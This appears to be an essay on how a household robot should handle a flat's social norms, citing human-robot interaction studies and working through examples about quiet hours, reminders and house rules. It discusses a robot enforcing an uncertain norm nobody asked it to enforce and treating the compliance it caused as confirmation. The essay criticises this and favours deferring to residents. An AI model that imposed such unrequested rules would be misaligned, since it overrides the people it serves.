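A later experiment largely rules that out. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, showed 80 people a man asking Pepper to steal a cash box. Everyone heard the same request, but Pepper either asked whether he meant the green box or the red one, or replied that it could steal neither because stealing is forbidden. People who heard the question considered the theft more permissible than those who heard the refusal, so Pepper's reply must have made the difference. The experiment can't show whether the question weakened the norm or the refusal strengthened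 it, because no group saw the request go unanswered. Both studies also measured opinions straight after a short video, and neither tested whether anyone behaved differently.

The second study includes a method for asking more safely. The robot simulates every possible meaning of a request and discards those that are forbidden or that it can't carry out. If several remain, it asks only about those. If one remains, it assumes the person meant that and says so. If none remains, it explains why. Suppose Dev asks for a knife, and the kitchen has a bread knife, a paring knife and Ruth's knife. The robot should ask whether he wants the bread knife or the paring knife, because offering all three would suggest that he may use Ruth's. But the method assumes that the robot already knows what is forbidden. If the robot is 70 per cent sure that Ruth's knife is off limits, telling Dev that it is forbidden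 would overstate the robot's certainty.

When a robot refuses an order, the reason it gives matters. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, studied orders that a robot shouldn't obey and would also have difficulty carrying out, from pushing an empty cup onto somebody to throwing hot coffee at them. Based on the replies people preferred, the researchers recommend that a robot always mention the norm the order would violate. If the household robot told Dev only that it couldn't reach the magnetic strip, he might conclude that borrowing the knife was fine.

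But Mott, Smith and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier study with 200 people and again concluded that a robot should match its response to the seriousness of the offence and use only some of the strategies that humans use to reproach each other. Ruth's sarcasm about the plates might be unsuitable for the robot. Criticism can also affect people other than its target. PsyPost's *New study shows that a robot's feedback can shape human relationships* describes an experiment in which a small robot commented on decisions that two people were making together. When its comments were consistently negative, the two felt more distant from each other. That robot was disagreeing with their opinions rather than enforcing a norm, but the result still seems a good reason for a household robot not to raise Dev's late wash at dinner.

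### How its conduct changes what people do

A robot also influences people by what it does. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups contributing to a common fund included a computer-controlled player, described as either a human or an AI. This player always contributed, matched the others or contributed nothing. How much people cooperated depended on how the group behaved, not on the label. However, the players saw only anonymous totals, much as residents who find a sink full of plates may not know who left them. If residents see the robot leave a plate there, they may not react as they would to a flatmate.

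The share of agents in a group also affects which conventions it adopts. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and language models repeatedly described things to one another. A small share of models helped the people settle on a human-like convention. With an intermediate share, the group had trouble settling on any convention, and with a large share it settled on conventions that came from the models. The flat has one robot and four residents, but if each resident also had a personal assistant, there would be five agents and four people.

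People may also start to treat one another the way they have learned to treat a chatbot. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, describes this proposed mechanism, called *norm leakage*. Someone who gives the robot orders all day without saying please or thank you may start to speak to Dev the same way.

The most predictable danger for the flat is that the robot will enforce its first guess and prevent a practice from changing. Suppose the quiet hour existed because of Ruth's early shifts, and she has changed jobs. Tomas is 76 per cent sure that the norm still holds when Dev starts a wash at eleven. If nobody objected, Tomas's estimate would fall to about 8 per cent, using the earlier figures for a flat where Ines is sometimes irritable, and he might wash late himself the following week. But the robot reminds Dev of the quiet hour. If Tomas gives the reminder the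 same weight as a reprimand from a resident, his estimate falls only to 72 per cent, and he goes on washing early.

The robot then treats his early washes as evidence that it was right. If it also starts from 72 per cent, or odds of 2.6 to 1, ten more early washes bring the odds to

2.6 × 1.4^10 ≈ 75, or 99 per cent.

This is a mistake, because the robot caused those washes. After the reminder, Tomas would wash early whether or not anyone still cared, so his early washes should not change the odds. A robot could avoid the error by remembering its own remarks and giving little weight to the compliance that follows them, but Tomas would still be washing early for no reason.

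### Appliance, guest or member

Whether the robot may remind Dev at all depends on its place in the home. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes how people expect different things of different relationships. In a relationship based on *care*, people help according to need and don't expect a particular favour in return. In one based on *transaction*, they keep track and expect something comparable back. *Hierarchy* gives one person authority over another, and *mating* covers sexual relationships. In a US sample, these expectations predicted people's moral judgements better than how closely two people were related or how close they felt to each other.

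Housemates often both care for each other and share expenses. Ines brings Tomas soup when he is ill, and they split the electricity bill to the penny. If the robot displayed a running tally of who owes what, it would help with the bill, but counting the soup as a debt would be insulting. The tally would also make keeping accounts part of how the residents relate to each other.

An appliance can enforce a norm without offending anyone. When burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm, nobody takes it as a reproach, because everyone knows the alarm responds to smoke. A guest follows the household's norms and may ask about them, but doesn't reprimand the hosts. A household member can object on their own behalf because they are worse off when others break the norms. A robot is hardly affected, since it doesn't get tired or lose sleep when someone runs the washing machine late at night.

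Earp and colleagues also point out that current AI systems can only simulate recognising what people owe one another. If Southwood and Eriksson are right that norms make people accountable to each other, a reminder from the robot doesn't hold someone accountable the way a frown from Tomas does. Xu and colleagues interviewed families who had lived with a reminder robot and found tensions around authority, even though the families had welcomed the reminders.

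Relationships with AI systems are also *layered*, because the company that provides the system shapes what it does. That company can change the system's behaviour overnight, which no employer can do to an ordinary guest. If a software update made the robot comment on unwashed plates, it would start enforcing a norm in the flat without any of the residents having asked it to.

The framework by Earp and colleagues describes how people judge conduct, but it doesn't settle what standing a robot should have. It seems safest to start with a guest's standing, which the residents can extend. If all four ask the robot to remind whoever finishes the milk, it can say it is speaking for all of them. If only Ines has asked, it should say so, so that Dev doesn't mistake her wish for a norm of the flat.

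### Complying, asking or proposing a rule

Suppose the robot is 72 per cent sure that the flat still has a norm against late washing, and running the washing machine at 11 p.m. would be useful about once a week. The robot could comply and say nothing, ask the residents, or propose a rule for them to adopt.

| Policy | What it gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Comply silently | Avoids breaches and interruptions | Needless restraint if the norm has gone, and a visible example that helps keep it alive |
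| Ask | Settles the doubt, and may reveal the reason | Attention, and a vague understanding may harden |
| Propose a rule | Gives everyone the same expectations, including the next tenant | Residents may apply it too strictly, and the robot influences its content |

The robot can decide whether a question is worthwhile by comparing penalties. Suppose, using invented values, that the penalty is 1 for a needless delay, 3 for a question and 10 for a breach. If the robot is 72 per cent sure that the norm applies, starting the wash has an expected penalty of 0.72 × 10 = 7.2, while waiting has an expected penalty of 0.28 × 1 = 0.28, so waiting without asking is clearly better than starting. But the robot faces the same choice every week, and after 11 weeks the total expected penalty for waiting exceeds the penalty for asking once. If it expects the answer to stay valid for longer than that, it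 should ask. If it were 95 per cent sure, the expected penalty for waiting would take 60 weeks to match that of a question, and the household would probably have changed by then.

The calculation leaves out how asking can change the norm. If the robot asks for the latest time it may start a wash, Ines has to name one. She says ten, though she has never minded a quarter past. Dev's wash at twenty past ten, once slightly inconsiderate, now breaks a rule that everybody has heard. By asking, the robot has turned a convention that depended on what the four expected of one another into an instruction. The experiments by Jackson and Williams don't test this effect, because they concern moral norms and found a shift towards permissiveness. But the example fits the finding that people judging whether someone has broken a rule give more weight to its wording than to its purpose.

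The wording of the question can reduce this effect. The answer to "Would a wash bother anyone tonight?" applies only to tonight, and Ines may well give a reason, such as that the baby has only just gone to sleep. The robot will have to ask again another day, which again takes up the residents' attention. It should also vary whom it asks, or Ines's view of the norm will gradually become the whole flat's.

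An agent that proposes a rule is deliberately trying to turn a convention into a rule, and sometimes a household needs one. When Oskar moves in, he can read a card on the washing machine much sooner than he can infer four people's expectations. Current models are also good at following stated household rules, even reversed ones. In the benchmark by Kim and colleagues, the robot receives a list of the household's rules, along with a reminder that it knows more than the rules and an instruction to check its memory when a request involves somebody's belongings, plans or an earlier event. A robot that proposed rules would need to treat its own rules as incomplete too.

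The residents should still decide. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose public institutions that would tell agents how a community classifies behaviour, staffed by people whom the developers haven't chosen. In the flat, a conversation over dinner could serve the same purpose. The robot could mention that it has seen both late and early washes and doesn't know what people want. It shouldn't offer a draft rule, since the first draft tends to shape the result. If the residents then settle on ten o'clock, the robot can suggest reviewing the rule in three months, so that the card doesn't stay in use after the reason for it has gone.
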